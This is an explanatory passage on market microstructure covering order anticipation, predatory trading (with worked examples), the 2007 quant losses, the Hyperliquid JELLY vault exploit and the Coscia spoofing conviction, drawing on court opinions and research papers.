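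The Canadian fast traders began competing with large orders sooner than the Swedish ones did, but the economists had chosen the two groups differently. Van Kervel and Menkveld took ten well-known firms in the Swedish market, while Korajczyk and Murphy picked Canadian accounts that behaved like market makers. A market maker who has just sold to a fund wants to buy the shares back, and so competes with the fund even without knowing the fund's plans.

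Sağlam tested whether more regular child orders make a parent order more expensive to execute. The data covered more than 20,000 parent orders in S&P 500 stocks, which one broker executed with VWAP programs for 146 investors from January 2011 to March 2012. Sağlam scored each order on how little its child orders varied in size, how evenly they were spaced and how steadily the total grew. An increase of one standard deviation in these scores was associated with 1.6 to 1.8 basis points of extra cost, compared with a median cost of 2.7 basis points. That is $160 to $180 on an average order of about $1 million.

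Shared information explains this result less easily than the Swedish one, because a fast trader who had independently found the same news as the fund would not care how evenly the fund had split its order. The extra cost of regular orders also shrank after the SEC banned "unfiltered access", which had let trading firms reach exchanges without passing through a broker's checks. One would expect this drop if some of those firms had been exploiting the regular orders.

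### Detection with machine learning

There is little published research on how well machine learning finds parent orders in live markets, and firms that do it successfully have no reason to publish their methods. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) calls it "all but impossible to accurately identify real metaorders" in the stream of orders. The paper instead groups public trades into artificial parent orders, which reproduce known behaviour of real ones, such as an order four times as large moving the price only about twice as far. The difficulty of identifying real orders is consistent with the evidence of anticipation, because judging that a large buyer is probably active is much easier than reconstructing one fund's exact trades, and a trader can profit from the rough judgement alone.

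Jafree and colleagues studied what a learning program does once it knows about a large order. They trained a market-making program by trial and error and put it in a simulated order book with a TWAP program. The market maker did well without the TWAP program, but without special training it lost money against one that traded nearly twice as much as the rest of the market. They then trained it against a TWAP program in a busier market and told it whether an order was running and in which direction, so it didn't have to detect the order itself.

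The market maker learned to profit from the price drift that the TWAP program caused, but it did not behave like a trader running ahead of the order. It held a median of 6 units while the program was buying and still held 4 while the program was selling, when it should have been trying to hold fewer. The market maker's higher profits did not necessarily mean significantly higher costs for the TWAP program.

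### Defences and their costs

A fund can vary the size of its child orders cheaply. If the pension fund's 100 purchases still average 600 shares but have a standard deviation of 300, the extra cost given by the formula rises by only about a quarter of one percent, because nearly all of it comes from the size of the whole order. Random timing is riskier, since the fund may finish late. Randomising size and timing doesn't change the direction of the orders. An observer who could have spotted the fund from two regular purchases may now need a run of ten, but the fund has to make far more than that.

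CXO Advisory relays advice to schedule orders by trading volume instead of by the clock, and to trade during bursts of activity. But a program that trades a constant share of volume still follows a regular pattern. A fund can also trade more slowly. In Sweden, prices took about three hours to reflect half of what the informed investors knew. But a slower order lasts longer, and the fast firms joined the orders that lasted longest.

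Many exchanges let traders hide some or all of an order's size. *Hidden Liquidity* (Bessembinder, Panayides and Venkataraman, 2009) reports that hidden orders made up 44% of the order volume in its sample from Euronext Paris. Exchanges usually put the hidden quantity behind displayed orders at the same price, so it waits longer to trade. A rival can still find it by sending small orders, a practice called pinging.

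Dark venues display no orders. In Britain, their trades take place at the midpoint, so onlookers cannot tell whether a buyer or a seller started them. But a fund may wait a long time for someone to trade with. Dark trading accounted for less than 10% of British volume in 2013, according to Aquilina and Ysusi.

Keeping orders off the exchange does not help if the other side can recognise them. *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers* examines brokers who sent child orders directly to high-speed dealers, apparently to avoid exchange fees. Each child order cost less, but the parent order cost more, and the investor bore that extra cost while the broker saved the fees. The comparison included investors who had forbidden their broker to do this, which makes it more likely that the routing caused the extra cost. The dealers seem to have detected the parent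 order very quickly because they knew which broker was sending the pieces.

Hiding a large order can be expensive, because market makers have to allow for the chance that an unexplained buyer knows something. On the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, traders can use a built-in TWAP order that publishes its direction, size and duration at the start. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 of these with 4.3 million unannounced parent orders and found that the announced ones moved the price about 9 basis points less by the time they finished. Part of this gap probably reflects differences between the traders rather than the effect of secrecy, because those with valuable information have good reason not to announce their orders.

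## Trading against someone who is forced to sell

A pension fund can slow down or stop if its purchases become too expensive, but other traders have no such choice. A hedge fund that bought shares with borrowed money has to sell some of them if their price falls far enough to cause a margin call, a demand from its lenders for more cash. An index fund has to sell its shares in a company that leaves its index, and a stop-loss order sells automatically once triggered. Rivals who know about such an obligation can often work out beforehand when the sale will come and roughly how big it will be, so they don't need to search the order book for traces of a large order.

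*Predatory Trading* (2005), by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen, models what large traders do when they know another trader is forced to sell. In the model, they often sell first instead of waiting for the price to fall and then buying.

### A worked example

Suppose a price starts at 100, falls by 0.1 for each unit sold and rises by 0.1 for each unit bought. Each trade executes at the average of the prices before and after it. A seller has to sell 50 units in each of two periods. If no one else trades, it receives an average of 97.5 per unit in the first period and 92.5 in the second, or 9,500 in total, and the price ends at 90.

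Now a predator sells 50 units alongside it in period one and buys them back in period three:

| Period | Seller | Predator | Price before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sells 50 | sells 50 | 100 / 90 | 95 |
| 2 | sells 50 | waits | 90 / 85 | 87.5 |
| 3 | finished | buys 50 | 85 / 90 | 87.5 |

The seller receives 9,125. The predator sells for 4,750 and buys back for 4,375, so it gains the 375 that the seller loses. The price falls to 85 before returning to 90, where it would have ended anyway, a pattern economists call overshooting.

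The predator makes nothing from its own effect on the price. If nobody else traded, it would sell and buy back at the same average price, 97.5. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this point to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation. It also distinguishes the predator from Veiby and Larsen, who caused the price moves they profited from. The predator's profit depends on the seller's later sales. If the seller didn't make the second sale, the predator would gain only 125, and if another trader bought 50 units in period two instead, it would lose 125.

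The predator can also do better than in the table. If it sells another 50 units in period two, its total gain rises to 500, even though those units fetch an average of only 85 and the price will settle at 90. Selling below the final price makes sense because the seller is still pushing the price down, and the predator can buy back just as cheaply afterward. If the predator could instead sell its first 50 units before the seller started, it would gain 500 from those alone.

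Selling before an expected forced sale is usually risky, because the forced sale may not come. Some blockchain lending markets remove most of this risk by letting anyone liquidate a borrower whose collateral has lost too much value, and by letting the liquidator fix the order of its own transactions. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) describes a liquidator who sells some of the collateral token, triggers the liquidation, which lowers the price further, and then buys the token back. The liquidator can calculate the resulting prices in advance. It doesn't need its own capital, because it can borrow the tokens and return them within the same sequence.

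### Why the number of predators matters

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's full model has two groups of traders. Long-term investors buy more only if the price falls, and don't try to profit from short-term swings. Large traders, such as hedge funds, do try, but limits on capital or risk cap the amount each can hold. The price is

p = μ − λ(S − X)

where μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the total supply, X is the amount that the large traders hold together, and λ is the fall in price for each unit they sell. In the worked example, λ is 0.1. The model also limits how fast the large traders can sell without paying an extra cost. When one of them gets into distress, the others learn of it and the distressed trader has to sell everything.

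A lone predator sells until the distressed trader has finished, and only then buys. Several predators face a further consideration, because each wants to buy back before the others raise the price. They therefore start buying while the distressed trader is still selling, and the price overshoots less. If there are I large traders, D of them are in distress, and each can hold at most m units, the overshoot is

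λmD / (I − 1)

In the paper's example, λ is 1, a third of the large traders are in distress, and the large traders together can hold 20 units. The price overshoots by about 3.3 with three large traders, 0.8 with nine and less than 0.3 with 27. Competition does not fully protect the seller, because even with very many predators, their early selling makes the price drop sooner and the seller sells most of its holding at low prices. Predators who colluded could act as one and push the price down further.

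If the other traders have enough unused capacity, they buy from the start instead of preying on the seller, because the race to buy outweighs the gain from selling before buying. With three large traders, one of them in distress, the other two sell if each holds more than half of its maximum and buy if each holds less. A lone rival has no one to race, so it always preys on the seller. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that competition cannot eliminate predation, because traders would leave capital idle only if they expected an occasional crisis in which to use it profitably.

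### How one forced sale causes others

Each large trader in the model has to liquidate if its wealth falls below a fixed level. A forced sale lowers the asset's price, which reduces the wealth of everyone else who holds it. When market participants expect more traders to fail, the predators sell for longer, and a trader needs more wealth to survive.

Suppose trader A can survive if everyone expects one failure but not if everyone expects two. B can survive two but not three, and C three but not four. Trader D then suffers a ruinous loss on some other investment. If everyone expects only D to fail, the predators sell briefly and A, B and C survive. If everyone expects four failures, the predators sell for longer and all four fail. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. But if a fifth trader, E, also suffers a ruinous loss, at least two failures are certain. Those two failures bring down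 A, A's failure brings down B, and B's brings down C.

In the "bear raids" before 1933, groups of traders caused such distress on purpose. They sold borrowed shares of a stock (short selling) because they knew other investors had bought it with loans. The falling price triggered margin calls and further sales. Automatic selling rules create the same opportunity. Before the crash of October 1987, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares as the market falls. The Brady Report, the official inquiry into the crash, found that some aggressive traders sold because they expected these institutions to sell, and that the institutions sold more in response. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that a fund should keep its risk rules confidential and flexible. They also find that halting trading and then selling everything in a single auction would reduce the overshoot, because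 predators could no longer sell as the price fell.

### When announcing a sale helps the seller

Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found that traders who announce the size of their orders in advance typically lower their own trading costs. An announcement can persuade market makers that the trader has no private information, and it gives people who might want the other side of the trade time to prepare. Their finding fits the lower price impact of the announced orders on Hyperliquid.

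In the worked example, suppose an announcement attracts enough buyers to halve the price fall to 0.05 per unit. The seller would then receive 9,750 if nobody preyed on it. If the announcement also attracted the same predator, the seller would receive 9,562.50, which is still more than the 9,500 it would get from selling secretly.

Funds that track the oil price hold oil futures, which expire, so they regularly sell the contracts about to expire and buy later ones. The funds announce these "rolls" beforehand, so anyone can trade ahead of them. In *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (2016), Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues examined individual accounts' trades around one large fund's rolls and found no evidence that traders systematically used predatory strategies. On roll days, spreads were narrower, the order book was deeper and more accounts supplied liquidity.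 Ruslan Goyenko's *Discussion* (2012) of an early draft describes predatory trading as Wall Street's conventional explanation for the funds' poor performance against the oil price.

Their explanation is resiliency, the speed at which a price recovers after a trade. In the worked example, every sale lowers the price permanently. Suppose instead that the price returns to 100 after each period. The predator would still sell at an average of 95 in period one, but in period three it would buy back from 100 upward, at an average of 102.5, and lose 375. A trader who bought 10 units from the seller in period one would pay 98 and could resell them in period three at 99.5. The seller would also gain, receiving 98 a unit in period one instead of 97.5. Similarly, in Bessembinder and colleagues' model, even a lone strategic trader helps the seller if temporary price moves reverse quickly.

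Rolling was still expensive. Bessembinder and colleagues put its average cost at 3% a year and attributed it to the sheer volume of trading. The oil results also come from an unusually favourable market. By Goyenko's figures, around 850 of the nearest contracts changed hands each minute on roll days. The pattern is less reassuring for changes to the S&P 500, which the index's owner has announced about a week ahead since 1989. Research that Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite found that the price of an added share jumped on the announcement, kept rising until the share joined the index and then partly fell back. One would expect this if traders bought first and sold to the index funds at the top.

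Predators therefore have the advantage when prices recover slowly, few other traders have cash to spare, and the seller can't wait. Announcing the sale works better when many buyers have room to buy more and believe the seller knows no bad news about the company. A fund facing a margin call may be believed, because the call need not reflect anything about the company whose shares it is selling. But the call leaves little time to find buyers, and the losses that caused it may have hit those buyers too.

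### August 2007: predation or crowding?

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short the ones they rated poorly, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little. But many of the models favoured similar shares. When one fund closed its positions, its selling lowered the prices of shares its rivals owned, and its buying raised the prices of shares they had sold short, so the rivals lost on both.

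Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that one or more large funds of this kind had quickly closed their positions. Because this happened so fast and moved prices so much, they thought a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk had probably needed to raise cash or cut its risk. The first losses then put pressure on others with similar portfolios.

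Their later paper with the same title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), reconstructed the episode by simulating portfolios based on five common ways of rating shares. The results suggest that funds began selling in July and continued until the end of the year. Khandani and Lo also identified two bursts of selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening until 13:00 on 6 August. A simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week, though it was profitable before and after. From this, they inferred that market makers suddenly withdrew capital beginning on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the shares that funds still had to sell.

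Predation could have produced these price moves, but so could crowding, in which funds with the same positions sell only to limit their own losses, as their lenders or risk rules require. A predator could keep its shares, but sells them because it expects to buy them back for less. Simulated portfolios can't show which happened, because they contain no data on who sold or whether the sellers bought back. The market makers' withdrawal is also ambiguous, because they could have left just to avoid losses.

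The evidence of predation is stronger for the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 than for the losses of 2007. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a study by Cai, who found that floor traders in Chicago exploited knowledge of the fund's short positions in Treasury bond futures. Khandani and Lo's results contain no comparable evidence of what traders knew about each other's positions in 2007. Crowding is enough to explain the 2007 losses, though some funds may have sold early because they expected others to sell.

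### JELLY and Hyperliquid's liquidation vault

In March 2025, a trader targeted the exchange Hyperliquid by creating a forced position and making someone else take it over. Hyperliquid offers perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Traders put up only part of a contract's value as collateral, called margin. When the margin runs low, according to Hyperliquid's public *Liquidations* page, the exchange first tries to close the position in the order book. If that fails and the account's value drops below two-thirds of the required minimum, a vault takes over the position and the remaining margin. Hyperliquid's users fund the vault and share its profits and losses.

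The vault's weakness was already apparent two weeks earlier, when it lost about $4 million on a large trader's liquidated position (The Block, *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss*, 2025). Hyperliquid said nobody had exploited the system.

On 26 March, someone opened positions in JELLY, a joke token whose supply was worth about $10 million. Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) traced a $4.1 million short position, which would gain if the price fell, and two long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million, which would gain if it rose. Together they almost cancelled out. According to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025), the trader then withdrew margin from the short account to force its liquidation. The order book was too thin to close the position, so the vault took it over. Meanwhile, large purchases of JELLY on other markets raised its price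 by about 250%.

The trader could lose no more on the short position than the margin left behind, but a 250% rise added about $10 million to the value of the two long positions. The vault bore the corresponding loss, which peaked at $13.5 million, according to CoinDesk's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025). To close its position, the vault would have had to buy JELLY in a thin market, pushing the price even higher.

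The JELLY trades resemble predatory trading because they exploited a position that the vault had to accept and could not easily close. But the predator that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe profits from the victim's trades, whereas here buying on other markets drove up the price. In their terms, the JELLY trades were closer to manipulation.

Hyperliquid had a second safeguard, called auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions to cover a loss that nobody else can absorb. OAK Research explains that it never activated because the exchange compared the loss with all the money in the wider pool, not just the liquidation vault's share. The validators, who operate the exchange's blockchain, then voted to delist JELLY and settled every position at $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short. The vault ended with a profit of about $700,000. (CoinDesk put the market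 price at $0.50, but the vault would then have been losing over $200 million, so this is probably a misplaced decimal point.)

The three accounts had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn about $6.26 million, and Arkham found another $900,000 still in them. The loss on Hyperliquid was about $10,000 if the trader recovered that money and about $910,000 if not. Neither figure includes gains or losses on tokens bought elsewhere.

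Critics objected that the exchange had overridden the market price to rescue its own vault. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reported that five validators belonging to Hyperliquid's foundation held more than half of the voting stake. It also cited the investment firm Galois Capital, which described the rescue as a "validator put", an unwritten promise to limit the vault's losses. Other market makers have no such protection. The head of the rival exchange Bitget called the response "immature, unethical and unprofessional", but she was not a neutral critic, because Hyperliquid's founder had earlier accused Bitget of dishonest practices.

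The foundation later refunded other traders' long positions as if they had closed at $0.037555, almost four times the settlement price, as Joel Lim reported in *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*. It excluded the accounts it had flagged. The refund answers much of the complaint about innocent traders, but not the one about the exchange's conflict of interest. OAK Research defended the intervention and noted that Hyperliquid had never hidden its partial centralisation. Tarun Chitra, in *Autodeleveraging* (2025), similarly argues that a fully decentralised exchange could hardly have responded this way. The trader could predict what the vault would do, but the validators could depart from the published rules.

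Hyperliquid then limited the vault's share of the pool, tied the maximum size of positions to a token's market value and made auto-deleveraging respond to the vault's own losses. The last change moves losses from the vault to profitable traders. During a market crash on 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

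The changes did not stop similar trades. In November 2025, a trader built a long position of nearly $30 million in another token, POPCAT, and let the exchange liquidate it. The trader lost $3 million and the vault lost $4.9 million, according to The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault*. After a later case involving the token FARTCOIN, ForkLog reported that the trader had lost about $3 million on Hyperliquid but had probably made substantial profits from opposite positions on other platforms. The validators could cancel the gains in the JELLY case because the winning positions were on Hyperliquid itself, but they cannot cancel gains on other platforms.

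## Michael Coscia's spoofing program

Michael Coscia, who ran a futures trading firm in New Jersey, moved prices with orders that never had to trade, unlike Veiby and Larsen, who had to buy shares and then sell them again. For ten weeks from August 2011, his software displayed large orders for a fraction of a second to make other firms' programs trade with his small orders on the opposite side of the book. It earned about $1.4 million in markets including gold, copper, soybean oil and the euro, according to the Department of Justice (2015). In November 2015, a Chicago jury convicted him of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. This was the first criminal conviction under the spoofing ban Congress passed in 2010.

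### How the program worked

Coscia had traded commodity futures since 1988 and hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write the software. Judge Kenneth Ripple described the trial evidence in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction. Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms".

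The software began with a small order, sometimes for only five contracts, at the price Coscia wanted. It then placed much larger orders, often for 50 contracts or more, on the opposite side of the book, each at a price closer to the small order's than the last. Once the small order traded, the software cancelled the large ones and ran the same sequence in the other direction to close the position.

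In one copper trade, Coscia's program offered five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), slightly above the market. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed offers for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The small bid was filled, and the program immediately cancelled the offers. The trade took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick on each of the five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders.

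The software canceled a large order if a timer ran out, someone traded with part of the order, or the small order on the other side was completely filled. The timer was usually set to between 100 and 450 milliseconds, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Kim, McGill and colleagues, 2018), Coscia's unsuccessful request for a Supreme Court hearing. Partial fills did not make the software cancel small orders.

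The exchanges' records show how differently the two kinds of order fared:

| | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

### The imbalance before and after

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined Coscia £597,993, published an example of the pattern without giving its date. Cornerstone Research's *The Legal and Economic Implications from Recent UK Spoofing Cases* identifies three sequences in the exchange's data that resemble it. One of them, in Brent oil futures on 8 September 2011, shows what other programs would have seen. A bid for 17 contracts appeared at the best bid price, $115.86 a barrel. Almost simultaneously, 125 contracts appeared for sale at $115.89, followed 86 milliseconds later by 89 more at $115.88. Another five were offered at $115.87, and other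 traders then filled the small bid by selling 17 contracts.

The FCA found that Coscia's large orders typically made up more than 75% of all orders within five ticks of the best price. Suppose that, before they arrived, the bids in this range totalled 70 contracts, including the small bid for 17, and the offers also totalled 70. The imbalance was then zero. The offer of 125 contracts raises A from 70 to 195, so

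I = (70 − 195) / (70 + 195) = −0.47

The next 89 contracts raise A to 284 and lower the imbalance to −0.60. The two large orders now make up 75% of the contracts on offer. Nobody has learned anything new about oil, but a program that predicts prices from the imbalance now forecasts a fall. Once the small bid trades and the large offers are gone, the imbalance returns to −0.14.

Stenfors and Susai (2018) explain in *Spoofing and Pinging in Foreign Exchange Markets* that a false offer to sell may lead buyers to cancel their bids, because they fear buying just before the price falls, and sellers to add orders, because they fear missing their chance to sell.

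In the Brent example, the program then reversed the sequence, placing large bids and selling the 17 contracts at 115.88. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a gain of two cents a barrel comes to $340. The FCA reported the same profit for its example, in which the trading lasted less than a second.

### The firms that lost money

The traders who testified against Coscia worked for sophisticated trading firms. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2021), a later opinion in the same case, describes their evidence in the most detail. Jonathan Eddy of D.E. Shaw said that his firm's program took order imbalance into account and was more likely to sell when the book contained more sell orders. After several large sell orders appeared at falling prices, the program placed a sell order. Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies said that each very large order had induced one of his firm's strategies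 to trade, and that Teza lost $10,000 in an hour.

A supervisor at Citadel described a loss of about $480 in roughly 400 milliseconds. Alexander Gerko, formerly a portfolio manager at GSA Capital, estimated a loss in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". His firm had begun to lose a substantial amount of money, which led it to notice that very large orders kept appearing on one side of the order book, vanishing and reappearing on the other, while the firm traded only with the small orders.

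In his 2017 opinion, Ripple reported that some traders left the market, but he described no other change in behaviour. Any firm that stayed would have found it hard to filter out the false orders. A program could have avoided Coscia's orders by ignoring every order less than half a second old, because his timer cancelled them sooner than that. But it would then have reacted to most genuine orders too late, after its rivals had traded on them.

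The victims' total loss is uncertain because Coscia's programs made thousands of anonymous trades. The court accepted his $1.4 million gain as a reasonable substitute for that loss when it upheld his three-year prison sentence. Ripple reasoned that everyone who traded with the small orders did so at a distorted price and necessarily lost money. The FCA, however, found no significant impact on prices in the markets it examined. A defence lawyer told the jury that no witness would claim to have paid anything but a legitimate market price, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Update from the Coscia Trial*.

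These positions conflict less than they seem to. The traders who sold in the Brent example received the ordinary best bid, but they still lost money if the false offers made them sell when they would otherwise have waited for a better price. The loss on each contract is the difference between that bid and the price they would have received by waiting, which nobody can observe. Coscia gained only a tick or two per contract in both the copper and Brent examples, which would hardly show on a price chart.

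### Were the orders real?

The defence lawyer Karen Seymour told the jury, "There was no illusion, because the orders were real," as quoted in the Chicago Sun-Times' *Brooklyn native found guilty in spoofing case in Chicago* (2015). Anyone fast enough could have traded with the large orders. Others did so, at least in part, more than 8,000 times, and Coscia honoured every trade. At a fill rate of 0.08%, only about 360 of 450,000 orders would have traded completely, so most of the 8,000 were probably partial fills that made the software withdraw the rest of the order.

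The defence also argued that short-lived orders were normal. Kim and colleagues say that more than half of other traders' orders in the same ten weeks lasted less than a second, and that 90.2% of those were completely cancelled. High-frequency traders have good reason to limit how long an order stands, since the price of gold futures once changed 89 times in one second. Each of Coscia's cancellation rules was also common. Some ordinary orders expire after a set time, and others cancel the remainder once part has traded.

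Coscia testified that the programs were meant to "make a lopsided market" and trade on whichever side was filled first. By his account, he had no preference between the large and small orders. If a small order traded, the software cancelled the large ones, and if a large order traded, it cancelled the small one.

The court accepted that the orders could trade, but held that real orders can still create a false impression of where the market is heading. Under the statute, spoofing depends on what the trader intends when placing the order. Stop-loss orders are meant to trade if their condition is met, and so are fill-or-kill orders, which trade in full at once or not at all. But Ripple concluded that Coscia had designed the large orders to avoid trading.

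Kim and colleagues objected that Coscia's orders were conditional too, because the software cancelled them only if one of three events occurred. In the *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Francisco, Cronan and Ellickson (2018) replied for the government that the appeals court had found that Coscia always intended to cancel the large orders. The objection has some force against the court's wording, since an ordinary order with a time limit is also certain to be cancelled if nobody trades with it. But the cancellation rules were only part of the evidence. Coscia's large orders were useful only if other traders saw them beforehand, whereas an ordinary market maker could still profit from quotes that others saw only at the moment of trading.

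The results also contradicted Coscia's claim of indifference. Hank Bessembinder, one of the economists who had studied the oil funds' rolls, testified for the government that Coscia had traded more than ten times as many contracts through small orders as through large ones. More than 60% of Coscia's orders were large, compared with about 0.25% of other high-frequency traders' orders. His software cancelled just over 97% of its large orders within a second, while the other firms cancelled just under 35% of theirs that quickly. Bessembinder also showed that the software had sometimes tried to cancel large orders milliseconds after they had been filled, so some trades happened only because the cancellation arrived too late.

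In an earlier deposition, the regulator's lawyers had asked why the software protected the large orders from being filled but not the small ones. Coscia replied that this was "just how it was programmed". At trial, he added that the small orders obviously carried less risk. That explains why a trader would cancel large orders quickly, but not why a trader so worried about the risk would place hundreds of thousands of them.

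Ripple's 2021 opinion shows that Coscia accounted for 96% of the large Brent futures orders cancelled during the period after a small order on the opposite side had traded. He cancelled 14,563 such orders, and everyone else combined cancelled 671. The 2017 opinion wrongly describes the 96% as his share of all Brent futures cancellations. The narrower measure is better evidence of spoofing, because it leaves out the routine cancellations that the defence relied on.

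The 2021 opinion rejected Coscia's request for a new trial. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Coscia* (2021), Coscia had cited data errors in one exhibit and had argued that the pattern was less unusual than prosecutors had claimed, because other traders were later indicted.

### When spoofing is profitable

A spoofer's main risk is that someone will accept the false order. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a trader who needs two shares. The cheapest two on offer cost 10 and 11, so buying them now costs 21. If the trader waits, every price in the book will move up or down by 1, and the two shares will cost either 23 or 19. If p is the probability of a rise, waiting costs 19 + 4p on average, so at p = 0.5 it also costs 21.

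The trader could instead display a false offer of one share just above the best ask and then wait. The offer makes a price rise less likely, but with probability q somebody buys the share. The trader then has to buy a third share for 1 more than the false offer brought in. The expected cost is

19 + 4p + q

If the false offer lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, and q is 0.1, the expected cost is 20.7, a saving of 0.3. If q is 0.4, there is no saving. Coscia's timer kept q low by limiting how long anyone had to accept a large order, and the partial-fill rule limited the loss when someone did. According to the indictment, the software also looked for stable prices because the large orders were then less likely to trade.

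In Tao and colleagues' full model, spoofing is more attractive when the trader wants many shares relative to the depth of the book, and when buying and selling interest start out evenly balanced. It also works better away from the best price. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) explain that a large order at the best price strongly affects the usual imbalance measure but is very risky, because an execution algorithm looking for a large trade might take all of it. Spoofers therefore usually place their orders deeper in the book.

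Orders placed farther from the best price are not necessarily less effective. Tao and colleagues estimated how strongly the quantity at each price level affects later price moves, and Fabre and Challet note that the estimated effect did not steadily decline with distance from the best price. A program that uses several levels of the book may predict prices better than one that uses only the best prices, but it also reacts to orders that cost a spoofer less to display.

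### Evidence from different markets

Until the end of 2001, the Korean stock exchange published the total number of shares in all buy orders and in all sell orders, but showed the quantity at each price only for the five best prices on each side. A spoofer could therefore inflate the published total with an order priced so far from the market that it had almost no chance of trading, and other traders could not see its price. In 2002 the exchange stopped publishing the totals, to discourage spoofing, and began showing the ten best prices on each side.

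Lee, Eom and Park (2013) studied trading around this change. According to Tao and colleagues, the study found that spoofing was profitable and that spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies with less transparent management. A study of index futures in Taiwan also found spoofing profitable and, according to Fabre and Challet, more likely when trading was busy. Coscia's software looked for calm conditions, which suggests that no single kind of market suits every spoofer. A busy market has more programs to deceive, but also more orders that might trade with the false ones.

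False orders can also move prices for longer than Coscia's did. In 2015 a London court penalised five defendants in a case involving the firm Da Vinci Invest, over trading in British shares in 2010 and 2011. According to Cornerstone Research, the traders placed large orders close enough to the best price to influence others but far enough away to be unlikely to trade. They used smaller orders, typically for about 100 shares, to improve the best price. After trading on the other side, they cancelled the large orders and usually pushed the price back. The FCA identified 1,862 incidents, in trading periods averaging 12 minutes, and found that the share price had followed the traders' orders up and down in almost every case.

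To estimate how often a spoofer could succeed, Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on orders for Bitcoin and Ether on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. For each new order, the network estimated the range of likely price moves over the next second from the size and timing of recent orders and their distance from the midpoint. Fabre and Challet then calculated whether a spoofer could have expected to profit from placing that order. In a sample of several days, this was true of 31% of large orders. These orders were not necessarily spoofs, because a genuine order can move the price just as much.

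How an order book responds to new orders also seems to depend on who trades there. Stenfors and Susai examined orders for five currency pairs over a few days in September 2010 on EBS, an electronic platform used mainly by banks. Trading in euro-dollar and dollar-yen reacted strongly to orders that seemed to carry information. These were the most heavily traded pairs, and EBS was a main venue for both, with many algorithms already active. Stenfors and Susai suggest that a currency's exposure to spoofing may depend more on the platform than on the currency's total trading volume. A large market may still be vulnerable if many of its participants react quickly to the same displayed orders.

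### Learning from a book that may be false

In Tao and colleagues' model, other traders never allow for the possibility of spoofing. In practice, they can learn to distrust large orders. Suppose a program gains one tick by reacting to a genuine large order and loses three by reacting to a false one. Reacting is profitable on average as long as fewer than a quarter of large orders are false. Above that share, the program does better to ignore all large orders.

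If every program ignored large orders, spoofers would have nobody to deceive and would stop. Large orders would then become informative again, and programs that reacted to them would make money. Some spoofing can therefore continue even when everyone knows about it. The economists Basil Williams and Andrzej Skrzypacz reached this conclusion in a formal model. In their model, spoofing also makes prices adjust more slowly to real information and widens the spread.

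The computer scientists Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied the same problem in a simulated market. Some of their traders ignored the order book, while others used it to estimate which prices other traders would accept. Without a spoofer, the traders who used the book did better and helped prices reflect the asset's value more accurately. A spoofer could mislead these traders and push prices in the direction it wanted. When Wang and Wellman let the traders choose their strategies again, fewer used the book. In most versions of the market, some still did because its information was still useful, so a spoofer could still manipulate prices.

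Spoofing also harms honest traders. A fund that openly displays a large sell order, as in sunshine trading, hopes to attract buyers. If other programs have learned to treat such orders as probable decoys, fewer of them will respond, and the fund has less reason to show its order. Its rivals then have less genuine information, even if spoofers never deceived them.

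## The race to trade on out-of-date quotes

Unlike spoofers, who mislead other programs with false orders, some fast traders profit from true, public information. When news comes out, they race to trade on market makers' out-of-date quotes before the market makers can replace them. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay before a computer's response takes effect.

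The news that makes a quote out of date is often just a price change somewhere else. If a share's price jumps on one exchange, offers to sell it on other exchanges are out of date for some microseconds (millionths of a second). A jump in S&P 500 futures in Chicago does the same to quotes for index funds and related futures around the world.

### Why the market maker usually loses

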